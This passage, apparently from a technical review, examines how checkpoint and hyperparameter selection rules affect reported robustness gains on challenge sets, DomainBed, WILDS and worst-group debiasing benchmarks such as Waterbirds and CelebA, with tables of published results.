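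Correlations among the standard sets (SNLI and the two MNLI evaluation sets) were above 0.95. Correlations between a standard set and a challenge set were low, especially for a numerical reasoning test and for a word-overlap test that adds irrelevant phrases to sentences. Part of the high correlation among the standard sets must come from early training, when accuracy on all of them climbs steeply, so their accuracies may not move together over the last few checkpoints. MNLI accuracy is still a reasonable guide to SNLI accuracy, but a poor guide to HANS accuracy.

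To test oracle checkpoint selection, they then split each challenge set into a development part (80% of the examples) and a test part (20%), and picked each run's checkpoint on either MNLI or the development part. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the test part, with standard deviations across runs.

| Challenge set | Checkpoint chosen on MNLI | Checkpoint chosen on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
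| HANS | 61.6 ± 1.57 | 64.3 ± 1.51 |
| Word overlap with added phrases | 59.9 ± 0.88 | 66.0 ± 2.70 |
| Numerical reasoning | 41.1 ± 3.49 | 48.2 ± 2.64 |
| Numerical, artificial sentences | 41.3 ± 3.19 | 47.6 ± 1.86 |
| Antonyms | 62.9 ± 1.60 | 67.2 ± 1.83 |
| SNLI-hard | 80.9 ± 0.33 | 81.0 ± 0.52 |

The HANS score rose by 2.7 points with no change in training. In the comparison by Utama and colleagues, product of experts gained 8.1 points on HANS. Researchers who chose the baseline's checkpoint on MNLI and their own method's checkpoint on HANS could therefore get about a third of such a gain from checkpoint selection alone. On the numerical test, selection alone would add 7 points.

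These differences are probably close to the most that better checkpoint selection could achieve for these runs, because the development and test parts come from the same challenge set and are likely to share templates. A real user would not have development data that matches the test data this closely. Zhou and colleagues advise against treating scores on these sets as benchmark results, because the sets are easy to overfit.

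Oracle selection did not reliably reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation fell on the two numerical sets, barely changed on HANS and tripled on the word-overlap test. If noisy selection were the main reason runs differ, oracle selection should have made them more alike. Zhou and colleagues conclude that different seeds produce models that perform differently on these tests, whichever checkpoint is chosen from each run.

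### DomainBed: fourteen algorithms and three rules

Work on domain generalization has the same problem. There the training data come from several sources, called domains, such as hospitals or drawing styles, and the test data come from a domain absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, complain that many papers choose hyperparameters by untested rules or do not describe their rule, so readers cannot rule out that the test data influenced the choice. They built DomainBed, a testbed with fourteen algorithms and seven image datasets, and trained 58,000 models. For each algorithm and test domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and chose among them by each of three rules.

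| Rule | Procedure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Hold out 20% of each training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the combined held-out data | Test data resemble training data |
| Leave-one-domain-out | For each setting, train one model per training domain, leaving that domain out and scoring the model on it; choose the setting with the best average and retrain on all the domains | Training and test domains come from one larger population of domains |
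| Test-domain validation (oracle) | Choose the setting whose final checkpoint does best on held-out data from the test domain | Labeled test-domain data are available |

Training-domain validation is the same as ID selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark. They include it to see how well an algorithm could do with better tuning, and evaluate each hyperparameter setting on the test domain only once, at the last checkpoint, with no early stopping. An oracle score can therefore be too high, because it uses the test distribution, or too low, because it considers fewer checkpoints than the other rules.

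They also repeated the whole study three times, with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and data splits each time. Their error bars therefore include random variation from the hyperparameter search, unlike those of studies that rerun only the best hyperparameters.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven datasets for standard training and four of the thirteen alternatives. CORAL pushes the features from different domains toward the same means and covariances. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain.

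| Average accuracy (%) | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| Group distributionally robust optimization | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no other method beat standard training by more than one point under any rule, and that none of the improvements was statistically significant. The one-point limit holds for training-domain validation and the oracle, but in their own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out selection. Despite this exception, the broad conclusion holds. The other methods did not pull ahead under oracle selection either, so their lack of a general advantage on these datasets was not due to ID selection. Replacing a small network with a larger one made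 much more difference, raising the accuracy of standard training by between 1.7 and 6.5 points on each of the five datasets where they tried it.

The near ties arise partly because most of the rival algorithms add a penalty to standard training, and some of their hyperparameter settings make that penalty negligible. A search that includes such settings can always choose something close to standard training.

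The choice of selection rule affected the scores more than the choice of algorithm. Switching from ID selection to the oracle raised the average score of standard training by 2.1 points. About nine tenths of that gain came from two datasets, the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita (46.1% to 53.0%) and Colored MNIST (51.5% to 57.8%). On the other five datasets, scores rose or fell by at most 1.2 points.

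Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its hyperparameters, because they consider an algorithm without such a rule incomplete. They also recommend that researchers who use oracle selection label the results as such and limit their access to the test domain. If the selection rule is part of the algorithm, a gain depends on which checkpoint that rule picks. In the invented example, the debiased run contains much better checkpoints than the standard run, which is informative about the method, but a user who can select only on ID data may not end up with any of them.

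### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the DomainBed dataset closest to a debiasing benchmark, because it has a deliberate shortcut, color, that reverses in one domain. Each image is a handwritten digit in red or blue, and the model has to say whether the digit is low or high. The label is noisy, so the shape of the digit gives the right answer only 75% of the time. The color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

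When the third domain is the test domain, color predicts the label correctly on 85% of the training images and shape on 75%. The best ID classifier follows color whenever the two disagree, and scores 85% on ID data and 10% on the test domain. A classifier that uses only shape scores 75% on both. The color classifier therefore scores 10 points higher on ID data, and any rule based on ID accuracy will select it, however many seeds or validation images the researcher uses.

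| Accuracy (%) by test domain | Color right 90% | Color right 80% | Color right 10% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, ID selection | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| IRM, ID selection | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| Standard training, leave-one-domain-out | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| IRM, leave-one-domain-out | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| Standard training, oracle | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
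| IRM, oracle | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |

Under ID selection, IRM and standard training are half a point apart on average, and both follow color almost perfectly on the third domain. Under oracle selection, IRM leads by 9.9 points, all of it from the third domain. The selection rule therefore determines whether IRM appears to do nothing on this dataset or to largely work.

Guessing would score 50% on the third domain, so IRM's 58.5% suggests that the chosen models relied much less on color but were still far from using shape well, which would have given them 75%. Oracle selection also raised standard training's accuracy on that domain by almost 19 points, although nothing in the standard training objective discourages the use of color. The selected settings were presumably ones under which the model had learned the color shortcut less thoroughly.

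Leave-one-domain-out did worst. Suppose the test domain is the one in Colored MNIST where color matches the label 90% of the time. In the two training domains, color matches the label 80% and 10% of the time. A model that learns the color rule from one of these will get only about 10% or 20% accuracy on the other. A setting that learns almost nothing scores 50% on both, so it gets selected. This would explain why standard training ended up at 50.0% and 50.1% on the first two domains. Leave-one-domain-out relies on the shift between training domains resembling the shift to the test domain, which it does not here. Without Colored MNIST, leave-one-domain-out trails ID selection by an average of 1.5 points for standard training, down from 3.4.

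The Colored MNIST result persisted when the study was expanded. In the 2020 preprint, which covered nine algorithms, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported accuracies of 51.8% for IRM and 52.0% for standard training under ID selection, and 70.2% and 58.5% under oracle selection. The average over all seven datasets was less stable. Under oracle selection, IRM was 0.3 points ahead of standard training in the preprint but 1.8 points behind it in the published version. Small differences in such averages are therefore a poor basis for ranking algorithms, even in a study that repeats its search three times.

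### WILDS and validation data from a different shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, uses OOD validation data instead. The validation set comes from domains that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. In Camelyon17, the training data comes from three hospitals, the validation data from a fourth and the test data from a fifth, which the researchers picked because its images looked the most different. This differs from oracle selection because the validation shift is only similar to the test shift, and from leave-one-domain-out because the researchers don't have to retrain on the validation domain.

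The table compares standard training with hyperparameters tuned on the ID validation set and with hyperparameters tuned on the OOD validation set. Standard deviations between runs are in parentheses. The datasets use different measures, so results can only be compared within a row.

| Dataset | OOD score, tuned on ID | OOD score, tuned on OOD | ID score, tuned on ID | ID score, tuned on OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
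| Camelyon17, tumors | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) | 98.7 (0.1) | 93.2 (5.2) |
| iWildCam, animal species | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) | 47.2 (2.0) | 47.0 (1.4) |
| FMoW, land use, worst region | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) | 58.0 (0.5) | 57.4 (0.2) |
| Amazon, reviews, 10th-percentile user | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) | 72.0 (0.0) | 71.9 (0.1) |
| Py150, code completion | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) | 75.6 (0.0) | 75.4 (0.4) |

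Selecting checkpoints by OOD validation was as good as ID validation or slightly better everywhere, and clearly better only on Camelyon17. The 4.5-point gain there is an average over ten runs that vary by 5 or 6 points each, so it is suggestive but could still be partly due to chance. OOD selection also lowered ID accuracy by 5.5 points and made it much less stable, raising its standard deviation from 0.1 to 5.2 points. ID accuracy can thus be stable partly because ID selection keeps only the checkpoints that score well on it.

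Koh and colleagues note the opposite result on DomainBed, where ID selection beat leave-one-domain-out. They suggest this is because the WILDS datasets have many more domains, while those in DomainBed are few and very different from one another, such as cartoons and photographs. They also mention differences in procedure. The number of domains cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest gain came on Camelyon17, which has five hospitals, and there was none on the reviews or the code, which have thousands of users and repositories. A better predictor may be whether ID and OOD accuracy conflict, as Teney and colleagues found on Camelyon17. A rule that uses more than ID accuracy can help only where the model with the best ID accuracy is not the one with the best OOD accuracy.

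### Newer tests of selection rules

Later benchmarks mostly support DomainBed's position. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, selects mainly on data from the training domains. It also reports oracle selection, but warns that the oracle leaks information. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests models on new combinations of familiar attributes. It finds that ID validation usually picks better models than validation on one held-out combination, but still leaves an average accuracy gap of 9.26% to the oracle. One combination is a small sample of the possible shifts, so OOD validation data may still be useful. The gap shows how much accuracy can be lost in selection when no data like the test data are available.

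An OOD validation set can also be too far from the task. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) fine-tunes vision-language models on a few labeled images and tests selecting checkpoints by accuracy on images retrieved from elsewhere. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the retrieved images, so this rule always chose the model from before fine-tuning. Averaging the accuracies on the training and retrieved images instead favored a late, overfitted checkpoint. Even with oracle selection, one checkpoint was rarely best on both ID and OOD test data, so evaluators have to decide how much each matters before any rule can work.

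How much a typical choice matters is harder to establish. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in five of six hyperparameter searches, the setting with the best ID validation score was not the best on at least one shifted test set. The gap can be small, though. One of these searches had five shifted test sets, and the chosen learning rate was best on three of them and scored 0.005 and 0.009 below the best on the other two, on a scale from 0 to 1. With several test sets and several close candidates, chance alone would often make a different setting best on at least one.

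In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 540 models with five algorithms on three DomainBed datasets and saved 51 checkpoints from each run. In 391 of the runs, at least two checkpoints were within half a point of the best ID accuracy. Widening the margin to one point brought in almost ten checkpoints per run on average. From these near ties, Liu and colleagues chose the checkpoint whose predicted probabilities best matched the outcomes on ID validation data, rather than the most accurate one.

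Across the 360 runs not used to design the rule, OOD accuracy changed by an average of +0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. Some single runs changed much more. The two rules picked different checkpoints in 264 of the 540 runs, and in 76 of those the new rule's checkpoint was at least a point less accurate on OOD data. Checkpoints with nearly the same ID accuracy thus often differ by more than a point on shifted data, which is about the size of many published gains.

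Liu and colleagues also ran a control on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Choosing the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy gave an average OOD accuracy of 80.73%, about a third of a point higher than the 80.40% from choosing at random among checkpoints within half a point of the best ID accuracy. ID accuracy is still needed as a coarse filter, though. When they selected on calibration alone, they got the untrained starting checkpoint in about 95% of the runs on one dataset, because its confidence was too low for it to be overconfident.

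No rule based only on training-domain data can always pick the best checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints give different labels to the same image, and the test data consist only of that image. Either label could be the correct one, and the best checkpoint is the one that gives it. The training-domain data are identical in both cases, so the rule makes the same choice and is wrong in one of them. This proof allows any shift at all, so a rule may still work when researchers know something about the shift.

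Rules of this kind have gained little so far. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a rule on two image datasets for which he had the test accuracy of all 64 candidate settings. The rule keeps the 16 settings with the best pooled ID accuracy, then prefers those that perform well and evenly when training domains are left out one at a time. He fixed the rule before evaluating it on two new datasets with 14 test domains between them. It beat plain ID selection by 0.097 points (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960), winning on five domains and losing on nine. Results on single domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. The interval includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm, so the result does not show that the two rules are equivalent.

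The order of Zaveri's steps matters as much as the result, because test data can influence a result through the design of the rule, even if the rule never uses them. In an earlier experiment, he reweighted a similar rule after seeing its results, and the new version gained 0.31 points on one dataset and lost 0.41 on another. A researcher who had only the first dataset could have reported an improvement. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, points out that test data can also influence results under DomainBed's protocol, when researchers set the hyperparameter search range after learning which values do well on the test domains.

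### How picking the best score inflates it

Choosing a checkpoint by its test-set score inflates the reported accuracy even if all the candidates are equally good. Suppose 20 checkpoints have the same true OOD accuracy, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the sampling error of a challenge set with 1,100 independent examples. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so reporting it overstates accuracy by an average of 2.8 points.

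Checkpoints from the same run answer most of the test examples alike, so a test set that happens to suit one suits the others too. This shared noise raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which is highest. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *ρ*, the inflation is √(1 − *ρ*) times what it would be for independent scores.

| Expected inflation in points, with noise of 1.5 points | Independent scores | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
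|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Best of 20 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Best of 100 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few candidates, and it grows slowly after that. Twenty neighboring checkpoints from one run may add less than a point, while 20 separate runs with different hyperparameters may add close to 3 points.

Picking the best score for both the baseline and the new method inflates both, and the inflation cancels only if both have equally many candidates and equally noisy scores. Debiasing methods often have more settings to tune, and their results can vary more. With the standard deviations that Utama and colleagues found on HANS (1.1 points for standard training and 2.6 for product of experts), the best of 20 independent runs would beat the average run by 2.1 points for standard training and by 4.9 for product of experts. Comparing the best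 runs would therefore make the gain from product of experts look 2.8 points larger than comparing the average runs.

On HANS, where most of the spread between runs is a real difference between models, the best run's score would be accurate for that model but misleading about the method. An advantage from sampling noise would disappear on new data. Zhou and colleagues and DomainBed selected models on one part of the shifted data and reported results on another, which removes the inflation caused by sampling noise but keeps the advantage of knowing the shift. VQA-CP's test set has about 220,000 questions, so sampling noise is only about a tenth of a point and nearly all of the benefit of tuning on it comes from fitting the shift.

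Selection on ID data inflates ID scores in the same way. Statisticians call this overfitting in model selection, and Zaveri notes that Cawley and Talbot analyzed it in 2010. The usual remedy is a separate ID test set that isn't used for selection.

### Avoiding the choice

The simplest way to avoid these errors is to fix the number of training steps in advance and report the last checkpoint. Its score is still one draw from a fluctuating curve, but it isn't inflated by taking a maximum, and the rule can't favor the checkpoint within a run that uses the shortcut most. The average over several seeds estimates what the training recipe usually produces. DomainBed's oracle selection method also uses the last checkpoint, to limit how much information from the test domain it can use.

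The drawback is that somebody has to choose how long to train, and that choice can favor one method. Where OOD accuracy falls late in training, as on Camelyon17, a long schedule would penalize standard training, and a method that only learns more slowly would look robust. Reporting the OOD score at several fixed lengths would reveal this. Another option is to average the scores of the last few checkpoints. In the invented example, the mean of the last three gives a gain of 6 points, compared with 0 under ID selection and 9 under the oracle. That mean describes the run well, but it is not the score of any single model that could be deployed.

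In weight averaging, the researcher averages the weights of several checkpoints, parameter by parameter, and tests the resulting model. SWAD averages over the stretch of training where the ID validation loss is near its lowest. The start and end of that stretch still depend on validation data, but the outcome no longer depends on tiny differences between neighboring checkpoints.

The newest evidence for averaging checkpoints comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested a version of SWAD that averages checkpoints 100 steps apart in a separate set of 180 runs on OfficeHome. It reached an average OOD accuracy of 62.62%, against 60.97% for their own selection rule, and its probabilities were also more reliable. They had included it only as a comparison, but its gain of 1.65 points exceeds the 0.2 points their rule had gained over plain ID selection on the same dataset. The two methods that *ERM++*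 (Teterwak, 2025) names as the previous best for a standard network on five DomainBed datasets also use averaging. One combines SWAD with a regularizer, and the other, DiWA, averages the weights of separate runs.

These results concern changes in visual style and location, and it is less clear how averaging would affect a model's reliance on a shortcut like word overlap. If every checkpoint in a run relies on the shortcut, their average probably will too. Averaging across runs could fail on MNLI, where Juneja and colleagues found barriers of high loss between BERT runs that handle HANS well and runs that handle it badly. Averaging the weights of one run of each kind might produce a model worse than either, even on ordinary data.

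Researchers who use a fixed last checkpoint or weight averaging must still choose hyperparameters, and ID selection can still pick settings that turn a debiasing method off. Validation data with group labels, as on Waterbirds, make that choice much easier but require knowing the shortcut in advance. Averaging over several runs can at least keep a lucky run from deciding the choice. GOOD is a graph benchmark that tests for shifts in data such as molecules. Its *Leaderboard* lists results for hyperparameters chosen on the average of three runs, which cuts the noise in each candidate's score by about 40%, and reports the mean and standard deviation of ten runs. If the ten runs are new, luck in the search does not carry over into the reported score.

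## Worst-group benchmarks and group labels in validation data

Waterbirds and similar datasets define groups of examples, so researchers can rank debiasing methods by accuracy on the group where each model does worst. They train models with each method under many hyperparameter settings, keep the setting and checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and report that model's worst-group accuracy on the test set. This procedure needs a group label for every validation example, even if the method doesn't use group labels in training.

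Benchmarks with a shared protocol are useful because baseline results vary widely between papers. With standard training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% in the original experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, 69.1% in the SubpopBench benchmark by Yang and colleagues, and 85.5% in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. All three fine-tuned similar pretrained image networks, but tuned and selected them differently. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings and selected by validation worst-group accuracy, while SubpopBench tried 16 and selected without group labels. A new method that scored 80% would be 20 points above the lowest of these baselines and 5.5 points below the highest.

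### Methods that need labels only for selection

Just Train Twice (JTT) is a typical method that uses no group labels in training. It trains a standard model for a few epochs, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which those examples appear many times. The early model probably relies on the shortcut, so most of its mistakes should be examples where the shortcut fails. However, JTT requires choosing how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat its mistakes. Idrissi and colleagues tried between 4 and 100 repetitions and used group-labeled validation data to choose among them.

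Methods that train without group labels commonly still use them in the validation data. Garg and colleagues compare their own method with seven baselines that don't use group labels in training. Four of the seven, including JTT and deep feature reweighting, use them in the validation data. The other three are standard training and two methods that try to infer the groups.

Labeling groups in only the validation data is much cheaper than labeling them in the training data too. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, has 19,867 validation images and 162,770 training images. But labelers must still know what the shortcut is.

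### Group DRO against simple balancing

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) needs a group label for every training example. It minimizes the highest of the groups' average losses instead of the average loss over all examples. Focusing on one group at a time would make training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight and adjusts the weights gradually. After each batch, it multiplies a group's weight by *e*^(η × loss), where η sets how quickly the weights change, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

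If two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.1 and 1.5, and η is 0.1, the harder group's weight rises from 50% to about 53% after one step and 94% after twenty. It keeps growing until the two losses are equal.

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO, JTT and standard training with four much simpler methods. Two discard examples before training until every class, or every group, is as small as the smallest one. The other two keep all the data but sample it so that each batch contains, on average, equal numbers from each class or group. Balancing classes requires no group labels.

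They ran each of the seven methods on four datasets. The shortcut is the background on Waterbirds, gender on CelebA (where the task is to recognize blond hair), a negation word in the hypothesis on MNLI, and the mention of a social group on CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they ran 50 random hyperparameter settings five times each, 7,000 runs in all. The table gives the test worst-group accuracy of the settings with the best validation worst-group accuracy.

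| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Classes balanced by sampling | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Classes balanced by discarding | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
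| Groups balanced by sampling | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Groups balanced by discarding | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Discarding data until the groups are equal in size scores 1.7 points below group DRO on average. The gap is entirely due to MNLI, since discarding data scores 0.9 points higher on the other three datasets.

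Idrissi and colleagues tested for differences among the methods that use group labels in training and, separately, among those that do not. Only two of the eight comparisons were statistically significant. Group DRO did better than the other methods on MNLI, and discarding data to balance classes did worse on CivilComments. The other methods may still differ. JTT averaged 7.3 points lower than class-balanced sampling on CelebA, but the gap was not significant with five runs and a standard deviation of 7.7 for JTT.

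They attribute the MNLI result to its weak shortcut. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and balancing the groups is a drastic remedy for a small problem. Discarding pairs until the six groups are equal would leave 9,126 of 206,175. Lost data cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same procedure keeps an even smaller share of CelebA (5,548 of 162,770 images) and still comes within 1.3 points of group DRO there. Judging whether one sentence entails another probably takes more examples to learn than recognizing blond hair.

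### The value of labels in the validation set

Idrissi and colleagues then removed the group labels from the validation data and chose settings by average validation accuracy. In a separate ablation, they kept the labels but allowed only weakly regularized models, meaning low weight decay and no early stopping. The table gives the resulting averages over the four datasets and the training time.

| | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst group, weak regularization only | Minutes per epoch |
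|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 | 39 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 | 64.2 | 74 |
| Classes balanced by sampling | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 39 |
| Classes balanced by discarding | 69.6 | 45.2 | 61.1 | 19 |
| Groups balanced by sampling | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 | 33 |
| Groups balanced by discarding | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 39 |

Selecting models by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points, far more than most of the differences between methods. Group DRO with group labels for all the training data and none for the validation data scores 65.6%, while standard training with labels only for the validation data scores 73.5%. On these datasets, group labels were therefore more useful for selection than for training, and a method that uses them only for selection still gets much of their benefit.

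Selecting models by average accuracy also changes the ranking of methods. Group DRO drops from first to second place, and JTT falls from slightly above standard training to 3.5 points below it. A paper that tuned JTT with validation group labels but tuned standard training on average accuracy would report a gain of 16.2 points for JTT, compared with 0.6 points if it had used the labels for both.

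Most methods depend on stopping early or penalizing large weights. With weak regularization, every method lost at least 6.5 points except discarding examples to balance groups, which lost 1.5. A large network can memorize the few examples from a small group, so the training loss eventually approaches zero in every group, and changing how much each group counts then has little effect. Idrissi and colleagues note that in a linear model that can separate the classes perfectly, reweighting has no effect on the final solution unless training is regularized. Discarding examples can change the solution by removing those that determine the position of the boundary. Group DRO and the sampling methods reached their best worst-group accuracy early in training and then declined.

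### Choosing by worst-class accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested whether a better rule for selecting checkpoints could replace the missing group labels. They trained more than 10,000 models for SubpopBench, which covers 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. On six of the datasets, they compared rules that need only class labels with an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy.

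| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Points lost, average of six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Worst-class accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any class, so computing it doesn't require knowing the shortcut. Yang and colleagues conclude that validation group labels may be unnecessary with a good selection rule.

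Much of the improvement seems to come from correcting for unequal class sizes. Yang and colleagues classify four of the six datasets as having imbalanced classes. Choosing by overall accuracy lost 13.7 to 30.9 points on those four, and 5.1 and 1.9 points on the other two. On CelebA, only 15% of the people are blond, so a model that rarely answers "blond" can have high overall accuracy and do badly on blond men. Worst-class accuracy penalizes this, and it is also more sensitive to accuracy on blond men. If that rose from 40% to 80%, accuracy on the blond class would rise by 2.3 points and overall accuracy by only 0.3, assuming the proportions in the training data.

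The rule fails if the shortcut works equally well for every class. Suppose two classes are the same size and the shortcut is right for 98% of each. A model that uses only the shortcut has a worst-class accuracy of 98%, while a model that does not use it and gets 90% of every group right has a worst-class accuracy of 90%. The rule would choose the first model, whose accuracy is zero on the two small groups where the shortcut is wrong. Colored MNIST has this kind of shortcut because color is equally reliable for low and high digits.

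### Newer proposals for selection without group labels

In *NeuronTune*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) try to detect a model's reliance on a shortcut from its internal activations. For each class and each neuron in the layer before the classifier, they compare the neuron's median activation on examples the model gets wrong with its median on examples it gets right. If the activation is higher on the mistakes, the neuron probably responds to something misleading, such as a land background when the right answer is "waterbird". They set such neurons to zero and retrain the last layer. To choose among models, they add up the absolute differences between the two medians over all neurons and classes and take the model with the highest total. They argue that a low total suggests the model has memorized its examples.

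Garg and colleagues build a classifier that splits each class into an easy branch, for examples the model got right in the first round of training, and a hard branch, for those it got wrong. They sort the validation examples by the branch the model assigns them to and calculate the accuracy in each. To choose hyperparameters, they use the lowest of these accuracies, the "pseudo worst-group accuracy", in place of the true worst-group accuracy.

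The table compares these methods with two that use validation group labels. BAM is similar to JTT but deliberately biases its first model. The classification-tree results come from Garg and colleagues' paper and the rest from Zheng and colleagues'.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | Yes | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |
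| BAM | Yes | 89.2 | 83.5 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| BAM | No | 89.1 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 79.3 |
| NeuronTune | No | 92.2 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.4 |
| NeuronTune, last layer trained on half the validation data | No | 92.5 | 87.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 |
| Classification tree | No | 88.0 | 86.1 | – | – |

The two BAM rows are the clearest evidence because they show the same method with and without group labels. The labels made no difference on CivilComments, almost none on Waterbirds, and a 3.4-point difference on CelebA. This fits the SubpopBench result that a sensible label-free rule loses a few points at most, while choosing by average accuracy loses 10 to 24 points.

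On Waterbirds, even a selection rule that ignores group labels benefits from them, because Sagawa and colleagues used them to balance the validation set within each class. Worst-class accuracy on this set is therefore the average of the accuracies on the class's two groups, whereas in a set with the training proportions it would be almost entirely the accuracy on the larger group. The colored-digit data that Garg and colleagues use also has a validation set in which color and label are unrelated.

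In an ablation by Zheng and colleagues, looking for misleading neurons in the training data instead of the held-out validation data lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.2% to 78.0% on Waterbirds and from 83.1% to 58.5% on CelebA. Balanced validation data cannot fully explain the difference, because the standard CelebA validation set was not rebalanced. The method learns from the model's mistakes, and a model makes few mistakes on data it has already fitted.

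The tree method requires the first model to rely heavily on the shortcut. Garg and colleagues calculate that if the shortcut holds for 95% of examples and the first model follows it 98% of the time, about 72% of the model's mistakes will be examples where the shortcut fails. By the same formula, that share drops to 17% if the model follows the shortcut only 80% of the time. The hard branch would then consist mostly of ordinary errors. They acknowledge that the method can fail if the small groups are easy to learn, and that pseudo worst-group accuracy may not always track true worst-group accuracy.

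### Validation sets with two examples per group

Even with correct group labels, a researcher may have too few examples of the small groups for the labels to be useful. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recreated this situation using artificial squares, two versions of CelebA, tissue images from two of the Camelyon17 hospitals and microscope images of ovarian follicles. They left the follicle dataset unchanged. Each of the other datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with 1% of the images in each small group, or eight for training and two for validation. The test sets were much larger.

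They trained one standard model for each of nine dataset versions and tried to repair each model with five methods. Group DRO, deep feature reweighting, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need group labels. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the model's internal representation, and RR-ClArC penalizes the model for responding to that direction. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), makes altered copies of images that change the model's answer and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. It then adds the copies whose true class has not changed to the training data. The table averages the published accuracies over the nine versions.

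| Accuracy (%) | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

All five methods helped on average, but worst-group accuracy stayed far below its usual level on the standard benchmarks, where group DRO averaged 80.5% in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. Deep feature reweighting, which does very well on Waterbirds, had only 32 balanced images to retrain on in most cases. CFKD did best, but its teacher, a model trained on a balanced version of the same data to stand in for a human expert, gave it information that the other methods lacked. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. Even CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy on one version of the tissue data, from 42.1% to 36.2%.

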